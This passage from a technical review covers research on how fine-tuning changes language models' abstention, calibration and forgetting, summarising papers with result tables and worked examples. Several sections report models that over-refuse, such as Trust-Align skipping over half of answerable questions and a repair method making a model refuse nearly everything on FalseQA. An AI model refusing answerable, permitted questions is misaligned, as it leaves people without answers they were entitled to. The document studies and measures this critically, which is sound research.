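*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests how models trained to abstain handle a new kind of question. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 300 of them depend on features that the game's wiki documented only after the benchmark's cut-off date. The model receives five retrieved passages from before that date and should respond that it lacks the information. Claiming that the new feature doesn't exist counts as a failure.

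Trust-Align and Abstain-R1 are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Abstain-R1 has its own prompt, which the researchers also tried on the original model.

| Model | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% |
| The same, with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% |
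| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 87.7% | 78.7% |

(The 98% follows from the model's accuracy, which was 49.1% over all answerable questions and 50.3% over those it attempted.)

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off and not beyond it. But they draw the trade-off line from the best results of other models, not by varying one model's abstention threshold. The original 3B model was far short of that line. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, attempted about as many answerable questions as the 3B model and correctly abstained on 71.3% of the unanswerable ones. Fine-tuning brought the 3B model up to the line, so the result is weak evidence about that model's own trade-off.

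The figures for Abstain-R1 suggest that training improved its trade-off between correct abstention and attempts. The prompt alone raised correct abstention by 40 points and lowered attempts by about 22 points. Training then raised correct abstention by another 12 points and lowered attempts by fewer than three. If training had only made the model more cautious, each further point of correct abstention should have come with a larger drop in attempts, because a cautious model gives up its least certain answers first. This reading is tentative because it rests on only one trained model and 300 unanswerable questions.

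Trust-Align looks more like the random half in the earlier example. It skipped more than half of the answerable questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 52.2%, hardly better than the original model's 50.3%. The original model had scored 43.2% on the questions Trust-Align skipped, so Trust-Align gave up many answers that would have been right. This is partly because its developers trained it to answer only from the documents, whereas this benchmark also lets a model use what it learned in training.

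### Calibration training that hurt arithmetic

Training can also do the opposite, improving a model's probabilities while damaging something else. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a requested distribution. "Calibration" here means that a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 should choose each number a tenth of the time. The study didn't measure calibration in the sense of confidence matching accuracy.

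They tried two recipes. The soft version trained the model on the correct probability of every possible next token, and the hard version trained it on numbers drawn from the distribution. Both typically cut the sampling error to between a half and a quarter of its original size, even for kinds of distribution that the training hadn't included. But scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, fell. These are averages over the 12 models, estimated from 100 questions per test:

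| Test | Original | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, strict scoring | 0.494 | 0.321 | 0.414 |
| GSM8K, flexible scoring | 0.645 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.538 | 0.582 | 0.576 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.495 |

The damage to arithmetic is a clear spillover, since the training contained no arithmetic problems, but it isn't clear that better sampling caused it. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that the models learned to give short answers without reasoning, because every training example was a bare number. If so, the format of the examples caused the damage.

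Their results also show that some of the loss was avoidable. On new settings of the distributions used in training, the hard version had a lower sampling error than the soft version in all 12 models, and it also lost less arithmetic accuracy on average. The soft version therefore fell short of the best possible trade-off between those two measures. We can't tell how close the hard version came to it, because the researchers didn't try to preserve arithmetic, for example by mixing in worked solutions.

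### How much do the published trade-offs show?

A comparison of two training recipes can make a trade-off between accuracy and calibration look more fundamental than it is. RLCR's comparison did so until DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy with better calibration. The preference-tuning runs by Slocum and colleagues are better evidence on calibration because they covered a range of settings. Theory and the penalty experiments both support a real trade-off more strongly for abstention than for calibration. Mixing unanswerable problems into reasoning training also lowers accuracy somewhat on answerable ones.

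These experiments don't measure the trade-off that matters most for spillover, which is between performance on the fine-tuned task and calibration on an unrelated one. Researchers could measure it by adding a loss for legal questions to training on film reviews and varying the weight of that loss from zero upwards. If a small weight restored calibration on law and left the film-review score unchanged, the original training could have reached the same score without damaging calibration on law. Finding a good weight might not take much compute, since Royer and colleagues found that loss weights that worked well in a small image model often worked well in a larger one of the same family.

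## Does the harm come from what the examples teach or from how far the model moves?

The harm probably comes from both, but their relative importance seems to depend on the kind of harm. How far a model's outputs have moved is a useful but imperfect guide to how much factual knowledge it has lost. For loss of abstention, the content of the training seems to matter more, because reinforcement learning can lower abstention even though it moves a model relatively little. Most experiments change both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

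Under both explanations, damage can occur without conflicting gradients. According to the habit explanation, a model trained only on questions paired with definite answers learns to give a definite answer even when it lacks the information to do so correctly. According to the distance explanation, damage grows as the model moves away from its starting point, whatever the examples contain. The second-order account is one version of the distance explanation, with distance measured in the weights. Researchers have also measured distance in the model's activations and in its output probabilities, and the choice of measure matters.

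### Training on facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the common conjecture that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned teaches it to make things up. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S factual questions many times, with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

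The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm until it had memorised them. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes they were clearly harmful. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy on new questions (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, memorising all of it lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. For seven kinds of question that the training didn't include, the coefficient on U was −3.0, so the same memorising lowers accuracy by 1.5 points.

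This fits the habit explanation, but it also fits the distance explanation, since 50 passes move a model further than five. Lower accuracy also doesn't show that the model has become more likely to answer, because it may have lost knowledge instead.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) gives more direct evidence that a model learns a habit from its fine-tuning examples. It reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the answers given for the unfamiliar examples in its training. Changing those answers to "I don't know" can therefore teach the model to respond that way to unfamiliar questions.

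In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) changed the examples in a different way. They split long, human-written answers into single claims, estimated the model's uncertainty about each, and cut the most uncertain quarter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on various mixtures of the original or the cut answers, then had the models write biographies and describe obscure subjects.

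Cutting the uncertain claims raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons. The second-largest gain was in Llama's biographies, where the share rose from 50% to 71%. But a language model judged Llama's answers to be less informative in all 16 Llama comparisons. It judged Qwen's to be more informative in 11 of 16, although Qwen's gains in truthfulness were mostly smaller than Llama's.

Some of the gain may come from shortening the answers rather than from removing unfamiliar facts. A model trained on shorter answers may leave out the obscure details it is most likely to get wrong. Cutting the same number of claims at random would show how much the shortening matters. Where every claim in an answer was uncertain, an apology replaced the answer, so the cut data could also teach abstention directly.

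In a second method, Wu and colleagues kept the original answers and added a list of the claims the model was unsure about. The trained models learned to add such lists, but the lists were little help in finding errors. The average of the share of false claims a model flagged and the share of true claims it did not flag was between 50% and 55%, while flagging at random gives 50%. The models had partly learned which claims counted as uncertain, but that uncertainty was a poor guide to which claims were false.

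### Overconfidence from facts the model already knows

In the OpenBookQA experiments by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, a larger share of known questions made calibration worse. This is hard to explain if unknown facts are the problem, because training only on familiar ones should then be safe.

When Llama3-8B was trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. By the end, its average confidence was above 85% on both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.85 after 600 steps, compared with 0.77 for known questions). More known data also worsened calibration in three other models, and in Llama3-8B when all its weights were trained instead of an adapter.

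A simple explanation is that a set of known questions is a biased sample. Suppose a model is right on 60% of science questions. On a representative sample, confidence above 60% would raise the training loss, at least until the model had memorised the answers. But if the developer keeps only the questions that the model gets right, the loss keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%. The filtered data contains no evidence that the model will get 40% of later questions wrong.

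Removing questions the model already knows does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on one science test and got worse on another. Their own method, CogCalib, keeps all the questions but adds a loss term that discourages extreme confidence on the known ones, which it identifies during training by their low loss.

Wang and colleagues report that CogCalib cut Llama3-8B's ECE by 57% on average. After training on OpenBookQA, the version that did best on unrelated subjects had an ECE of 3.5 to 9.5 points on business, culture, history and psychology, compared with 17.6 to 23.4 after ordinary SFT. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA was 86.2%, compared with 84.8% after ordinary SFT. Applying the extra term to every question, or to randomly chosen ones, lowered accuracy on the trained tasks.

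### Do these findings clash?

Mostly they don't, because Gekhman and colleagues counted wrong answers while Wang and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy. Suppose two models are overconfident on every kind of question:

| Training questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly known | 80% | 95% | 0.15 |
| Mostly unknown | 70% | 73% | 0.03 |

The model trained on unknown questions makes more mistakes but is better calibrated. Both findings would be true of this pair.

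The findings on accuracy conflict, though. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on a larger share of unknown facts lowered accuracy, whereas Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the trained tasks rose as they removed questions the model already knew. The difference in training material may explain the conflict. Learning where one obscure village is doesn't help a model locate another, but a hard science question may teach it something that applies to other science questions.

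Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on facts the model only sometimes got right gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. So a developer who filters out every fact the model doesn't always get right may lose accuracy as well as calibration.

None of this tells us much about abstention, which neither group measured.

### Distance as a predictor of forgetting

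Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a single quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, with either SFT or GRPO, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, SFT had substantially lowered the benchmark scores, while GRPO had barely lowered them.

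The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. (This divergence was averaged over the original model's responses, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the tuned model's.) A curve based on this number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier, which could be trained to completion and measured more exactly, it explained 96%. Changes in the classifier's activations explained only 52% to 55%, and changes in its weights 34% to 58%.

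The classifier also shows why reinforcement learning moves the model less. Its new task was to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a right answer for an even one. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original model gives probability 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "8" and 0.2 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own right answers, which raises "4" to 0.625 and "8" to 0.375. SFT that always labels even digits "8" moves all the probability to "8". Both new models are perfect at the task, but their KL divergence from the original, averaged over the new model's answers, is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, after reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.3), or 1.20, after SFT.

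When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the SFT labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm, at least in a small classifier.

### Where distance predicts badly

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that GRPO forgets less than SFT, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. These are their results for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

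| Trained on | Method | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | SFT on the model's own right answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| MMLU | SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | SFT on the model's own right answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | SFT on a larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

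GRPO on the puzzles moved the model more than ten times as far as SFT on its own answers to MMLU questions (a divergence of 34.9 against 3.0), yet it did far less damage. That comparison may be unfair, because divergences on different tasks may not be on the same scale. But distance also predicts forgetting poorly within a task. Across the two models and three tasks that Chen and colleagues report, the version of SFT that moved the model further caused more forgetting in only two of six cases.

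Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to on-policy data, which are responses that the model itself generates during training. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made little difference. SFT on answers that the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it. So the distance the model moves may be partly a symptom of training on text that the current model wouldn't have written.

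### The same examples with less movement

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two explanations. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell about 15 points from its peak.

They then trained on the same facts with self-distillation. This method penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier snapshot, which had learned the question format but none of the new facts. Accuracy on the old facts now fell by only two points, and the model learned almost as many new ones. The examples were the same, so limiting the change in output probabilities must have prevented most of the damage. Limiting changes to the weights instead worked much less well. But the snapshot's probabilities also carry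 information, so where the snapshot's confidence was low, the penalty favoured keeping the model's confidence low.

In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues varied how many new facts they taught the model and what the facts were about. Some were about invented places with plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others were about random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Forgetting grew sharply as they added facts about the plausible names, but there was almost none with the codes, even after a million facts.

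This is a problem for the habit explanation, because both sets train the model to assert things it didn't know. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly disturb stored facts about similar things. But they measured forgetting and not abstention, so a model that had learned a million facts about codes might remember everything it knew before and no longer say "I don't know".

### Abstention after learning new facts

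In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured abstention. They taught Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts, either invented or from news published after the models' training, and then asked unrelated questions the models had no way of answering. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, abstention was zero in all six combinations of model and dataset. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025 (Pope Francis's), the original Llama model said it had no information. After fine-tuning on invented facts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

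Shen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning displaces the activations that support abstention. Their remedy, SEAT, has two parts. It freezes most of the weights, chosen at random, and it replaces the subject of each training question with a made-up one, then penalises the model for responding differently from the original. These are the shares of unanswerable questions on which Llama abstained after learning one set of invented facts, as judged by people:

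| Method | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Training all weights | 0.000 |
| LoRA | 0.000 |
| Made-up subjects only | 0.630 |
| Frozen weights only | 0.806 |
| Both (SEAT) | 0.954 |

Models trained with SEAT learned the new facts almost as well as models given ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.995 compared with 1.000. They also still answered 99% of ordinary factual questions correctly on average, so SEAT didn't make them abstain on everything.

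Freezing weights is the better test of whether distance causes the harm, because it leaves the examples unchanged. The rise from 0.000 to 0.806 suggests that what the examples teach isn't enough to destroy abstention if the model can't move freely. The penalty that uses made-up subjects is harder to interpret. The original model tends to abstain when it doesn't recognise a subject, so the penalty also gives the model being trained examples of when to abstain.

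LoRA's score of zero shows that training few parameters isn't enough by itself. Shen and colleagues assume that small changes in the model's output scores make only small changes in its tendency to abstain. Under that assumption, they prove that abstention can't change much unless the final activations on unanswerable questions also move. But activations could move a long way without changing abstention, if they move in directions unrelated to it.

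### If reinforcement learning moves less, why does abstention fall?

On-policy reinforcement learning disturbs other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics made small models refuse fewer unanswerable factual questions. If the harm came mainly from how far the model moves, RLVR should have affected abstention fairly little.

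Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. mostly measured accuracy on other tasks, and accuracy doesn't fall when a model guesses instead of abstaining.

The other part is that a small average movement can hide a large change in one behaviour. Suppose a model says "I don't know" on 2% of mathematics problems, and training cuts this to 0.1% without changing anything else. The KL divergence on mathematics is

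0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.001) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.999) = 0.04

which is a tenth of the smallest value in the table from Chen and colleagues. The odds of abstaining have fallen by a factor of about 20. If the odds fell by the same factor on unanswerable questions, where the model used to abstain 30% of the time, it would now abstain about 2% of the time. By the usual measure the model has barely moved, but it has almost stopped abstaining.

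So how far the model moves on the trained task can't fully explain lost abstention. It also matters which behaviours the training affects, and a reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" discourages abstention. Adding unanswerable problems to that training raised refusals on factual questions too, which also suggests that what the examples teach matters. Still, the evidence that RLVR lowers abstention comes mainly from small models.

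### Varying content and distance separately

Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on two versions of the same mathematics questions. In one version, every question would have a definite answer. In the other, a fifth of the questions would lack a necessary detail, and the correct response would be to say so. Researchers would train separate copies on each version with different strengths of self-distillation, saving each copy at regular intervals. They could then compare saved models that had moved equally far from the original, measuring the distance on neutral prompts as well as on the mathematics questions.

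The test would measure abstention and calibration on law or medicine, using both answerable and unanswerable questions. If distance causes the damage, models that have moved equally far should abstain about equally often, whichever answers they learned from. If a learned habit of answering causes it, the models that always saw a definite answer should abstain less at every distance. Both could contribute, and the gap between the two groups would then show how much the examples matter.

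A third group of models could learn facts about random codes, as in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. This training seems to cause almost no forgetting of old facts, but it still rewards the model for answering every question. If these models stopped abstaining, forgetting would be a very unlikely cause.

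## Is the model's awareness of its uncertainty destroyed or only unexpressed?

The model's awareness of its uncertainty is probably mostly unexpressed, at least when something in the question makes it unanswerable. When models answer such questions anyway, their activations still distinguish these questions from ordinary ones, and a short instruction or a little training can make the models abstain much more often. There is much less evidence about questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, and these matter more for calibration.

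### Reading answerability from activations

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called hidden activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns this list into a probability, for example the probability that a question is unanswerable:

probability = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled questions without changing the model. Suppose there are only two activations, w is (1.5, −1) and b is −1. A question with activations (2, 1) then gets sigmoid(1), or 0.73, and one with activations (0.5, 1) gets sigmoid(−1.25), or 0.22. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that a linear probe is simple enough to read what the activations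 encode instead of learning the task itself.

Shi, Wang and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts to answer. Afterwards the model was much less honest on FalseQA, which tests whether a model notices that a question rests on a false premise. They then applied probes fitted to the original model's activations to the fine-tuned model, without refitting them. The probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a high AUROC. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned model still encodes the distinction in much the same way.

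In a second experiment, they trained the fine-tuned model on examples of when to say "I don't know". Its honesty recovered substantially within 60 training steps, which they take as a further sign that the underlying ability had survived.

### Putting the old neurons back

If fine-tuning damages only the expression of uncertainty, a developer might repair it by undoing the changes to the neurons that control expression. Shi, Wang and colleagues call their method for this honesty-critical neurons restoration (HCNR). It starts by scoring how much each neuron matters for honesty and for the fine-tuned task, using 128 examples of each. The score is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights. A neuron's priority is

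honesty score × log(honesty score / task score)

A neuron with an honesty score of 4 and a task score of 1 has a priority of 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5. If both scores are 4, the priority is zero, because the neuron matters as much for the task as for honesty.

HCNR selects the highest-priority half of the neurons in each layer, then finds the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning changed those neurons most. It resets the selected neurons in those layers to their values before fine-tuning, which affects 20% of the model's parameters. Because the other neurons keep their fine-tuned values, a final step adjusts the reset neurons to bring each layer's output on the honesty examples closer to the original model's. It calculates the adjustment from second derivatives, without further training.

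The researchers compared HCNR with DPO and with ORPO, which combines SFT and preference tuning in one loss. The table gives averages over five tests of unanswerable questions. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. Averages in italics are calculated from the individual tests.

| Method | Examples used | F1 | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy |
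|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | none | *52.0* | *31.1* | 30.7% |
| DPO | 5,000 | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.0% |
| ORPO | 9,000 | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.6% |
| HCNR | 256 | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

HCNR did slightly better than DPO and ORPO on every measure. It took about four minutes, while DPO took 43 and ORPO took 31. HCNR also did best after fine-tuning on medical questions.

According to the paper's abstract, the repair recovers 33.25% of the compromised honesty, which would leave two thirds of the loss. The comparison table can't confirm this because it has no scores for the model before fine-tuning. Relative to the unrepaired model, average F1 rose by 40% after fine-tuning on HotpotQA and by 28% after fine-tuning on the medical questions, so the 33.25% may be an average relative improvement instead of the share of lost honesty recovered.

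The results also don't show that honesty depends on a few particular neurons. The refusal gap after fine-tuning on HotpotQA was 36.3 points when the researchers reset randomly chosen neurons but kept the final adjustment, and 33.1 when they reset the selected neurons but skipped the adjustment. The adjustment seems to matter at least as much as the selection, and because it is calculated from the honesty examples, it could add new behavior as well as restore what was there before.

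### Refusing more or refusing better?

Like recall, F1 can rise just because a model refuses indiscriminately. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything has an F1 of 67%. Another method in the comparison mixed "I don't know" examples into the HotpotQA training. The resulting model had an F1 of 67% on FalseQA but a refusal gap of only two points, so it must have refused nearly everything.

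If r is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions and f is the rate on answerable ones, then on an evenly split test

F1 = 2r / (r + f + 1)

The refusal gap is r − f, so the two published figures are enough to work out both rates. Assuming that half the FalseQA questions have a false premise, the results are:

| Model | F1 | Refusal gap | Refused, false premise | Refused, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
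| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 56.5 | 23.3 | 50% | 26% |
| After training on honesty examples | 68.6 | 20.9 | 86% | 65% |
| After HCNR | 68.3 | 17.6 | 89% | 71% |

Both repairs made the model refuse far more questions of both kinds and narrowed the gap. The second row casts particular doubt on the 60-step result, which came from the same kind of honesty training and the same test. A model can quickly learn to refuse more often even if fine-tuning has destroyed its ability to tell the questions apart. A fast recovery is therefore weak evidence that the ability was only suppressed, unless the refusals are also selective.

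HCNR did better on the other four tests, which include questions about invented concepts and questions with no known answer. The refusal gap widened by 9 to 22 points on these tests, so at least some of the added abstention was selective.

### Doubt in reasoning traces

Reasoning models offer another kind of evidence because they write out their reasoning before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues normally had a judge assess abstention from the final answer alone. When the judge was also given the reasoning, it found more expressions of uncertainty, even though the final answers were still definite.

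Expressions of doubt don't show that a model has identified the unanswerable questions, since it may express doubt about everything. Counting the reasoning as part of the response also lowered abstention precision, especially for s1, whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty, and that a better prompt can mask this but not fix it.

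*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) makes that conclusion look too strong. Liu, Liu and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of five reasoning models as they worked through pairs of mathematics problems, one answerable and one not. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes correctly classified more than 80% of the problems as answerable or unanswerable.

Liu and colleagues then intervened whenever the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable. They inserted an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if any information was missing, and let the model finish early. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised abstention on unanswerable problems from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by one point.

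Much of that gain came from the inserted instruction, since abstention reached only 26.1% without it. But the probe also contributed. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, abstention was 73.9% when the probe was the trigger, compared with 41.6% when the trigger was the model answering "I don't know" after being interrupted. The activations therefore contained information about answerability that the model's interim answers didn't reveal.

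### Ten updates on one problem

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained a model to abstain more often using a single problem. The problem gives the per-minute price of a payphone call after the first 16 minutes, omits the price of those 16 minutes, and asks what a 36-minute call would cost. A frozen copy of the model is instructed to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The model in training receives no instruction. At each step it writes 32 responses, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. Nobody supplies a correct answer or labels the problem as unanswerable.

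After ten steps, they tested the models without any instruction on seven sets of questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science:

| Model | Abstention before | With the instruction, no training | After training | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 64.1% | 84.7% → 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% | 90.6% → 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

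This is better evidence of an unused ability than the 60-step recovery, because the abstentions were selective. Needless abstention by the 4B model rose only from 0 to 3.2%. One payphone problem can't have taught the model which history questions lack a necessary detail, so it must already have been able to tell. The instruction alone also shows this, since it raised abstention by 28 points without any training.

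The content of the training problem mattered little as long as something was missing. Training on a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised the 4B model's abstention to 76.2%. When Li and Gu restored the missing price to the payphone problem, training on it did not help.

About three quarters of the 4B model's additional abstentions after training came from answering less often when its reasoning had already identified the missing information. Before training, it identified the gap in 316 of 404 unanswerable questions but still answered 135 of those 316, or 42.7%. After training, it identified the gap in 356 and answered only 16 of them, or 4.5%. A probe fitted to the untrained model's activations worked equally well on the trained model, with an average AUROC of 0.957 before training and 0.955 after.

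Li and Gu didn't test a version of the models from before reasoning training, so abstention may have been low all along. Their results therefore don't show that they restored something this training had suppressed.

### Does the model use what a probe can find?

Information that a probe can detect need not affect the model's answers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines a linear probe as a test of what the activations represent, independent of whether the model uses it. Unanswerable questions are often ordinary questions with a sentence deleted, so a probe might detect the abrupt wording left by the deletion, even if that wording has no effect on whether the model answers.

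A better test is to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, did this with mathematics and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. In 11 models, a single direction in the activations separated these questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94. Pushing the activations along that direction made several models more likely to point out the problem, and pushing them the other way made them less likely to do so. In the clearest cases, the effect was 33 to 52 points larger than when pushing in a random direction. This suggests that models can use the information that a question has no valid answer, even though they often don't.

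Du and Hu also found that this direction is almost perpendicular to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.087. The two were similarly close to perpendicular in base models, so the failure to act on the information may predate fine-tuning. In that case, the information is unexpressed but not suppressed, because fine-tuning didn't break a working connection.

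In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. Across ten models, the most likely first word of an answer scored higher than the most likely first word of an abstention on 27% of unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers tended to make answering more likely, and components in later layers made it less likely, but often not by enough.

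Amplifying the components that favour abstention barely reduced the wrong decisions to answer, even at a thousand times their normal strength, so a weaker abstention signal does not fully explain the effect of fine-tuning. But a small classifier that read the same components improved the accuracy of decisions about whether to answer by 12.2 points, which again suggests that the model makes poor use of the information it has.

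### Gaps in the model's own knowledge

Nearly all this evidence concerns questions with a flaw that a sufficiently careful reader could find in the prompt, such as a false premise, a missing price or an impossible calculation. But a question about when a particular village got its first post office reads the same whether or not the model has learned the answer. A probe that still detects false premises after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the model can still tell the facts it knows from those it doesn't.

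The second ability may also be more fragile. Fine-tuning on new facts can damage stored ones, so a model might lose a fact without losing its confidence in it. Shen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning displaces the activations behind abstention. The FalseQA probes don't rule this out, because Shen and colleagues tested a different kind of question.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing knowledge gaps. In all three domains it covers, linear probes had a lower ECE than the models' stated confidence. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples from the same domains, which can lower ECE without revealing anything about individual answers. The paper also doesn't compare models before and after fine-tuning.

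### Does reinforcement learning distort the representations?

Ma and colleagues claim that RLVR does more than suppress the expression of uncertainty. It also significantly distorts the model's internal representation, they argue, so correcting confidence afterwards is ineffective. As evidence, they trained a small neural network to predict whether the GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. Its AUROC on AIME24 was only 0.642.

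But this network's inputs were the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens, which are part of the model's output, not its hidden activations. The low score also mostly reflects a weak classifier that failed to extract the information in those outputs. The probability of the whole response had an AUROC of 0.736 on the same test, hardly lower than the 0.750 before GRPO.

The weakness may be partly because Ma and colleagues trained the network to predict the average success rate over repeated attempts at a problem. This encourages it to give right and wrong attempts at the same problem the same confidence, while AUROC measures how well confidence separates them. On three code tests, the classifier's AUROC was within about 0.02 of the GRPO model's own.

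A poor classifier doesn't show that the representations are intact, either. GRPO lowered AUROC somewhat on average in these experiments, although Fan and colleagues found that AUROC rose after similar training. To test for distortion, researchers would have to fit probes to the activations before and after RLVR. Even then, a probe might be little better than a measure based on the outputs. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted how sensitive models were to misleading shortcuts in physics questions, with an AUROC of 0.76 for a probe and 0.73 for a measure based on output entropy, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

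### What suppression would predict about the cost of repair

If fine-tuning only suppresses how a model expresses uncertainty, a few examples should be enough to repair it. The repair should also work on kinds of unanswerable question that the examples don't include, and leave answers to other questions mostly unchanged. If fine-tuning destroys the model's awareness of its uncertainty, a few examples could still make it abstain more often, but they couldn't make it abstain on the right questions. The model would need enough data to learn again to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and it would probably improve most on questions similar to the new examples.

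Comparing a model that was good at abstaining before fine-tuning with one that never was would separate relearning from recovery. If both improved equally fast on the same examples, their speed would not be evidence of what the first model had retained. If the first model's awareness of its uncertainty was only suppressed, that model should recover faster than the second and show a wider refusal gap at the same overall refusal rate.

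A small amount of further training may restore a model's ability to express uncertainty about gaps in its knowledge if its awareness of them was only suppressed, but not if it was destroyed. Suppose a fine-tuned model's activations still separate the answers it will get right from those it will get wrong, but it always states 95% confidence. A few hundred labelled answers might be enough to teach it to base its stated confidence on that difference. If the activations no longer separate them, the same examples could teach the model to state a lower confidence, such as 60%, but it would do so for right and wrong answers alike.

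## Which mitigations have had a measured effect?

Several mitigations have had a measured effect, but few researchers have tested them on tasks outside the training. One of the largest effects on such tasks came from adding unanswerable problems to mathematics training, which made models say "I don't know" to factual questions far more often, and possibly too often. Training a model to state its confidence also helps on new subjects, though less than on those covered in training.

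Refitting the conformal threshold after training is the most dependable way to restore coverage, but it requires labelled examples from every task the developer wants to protect. Methods designed to prevent forgetting preserve a model's accuracy much better than its calibration.

### Adding unanswerable problems to the training data

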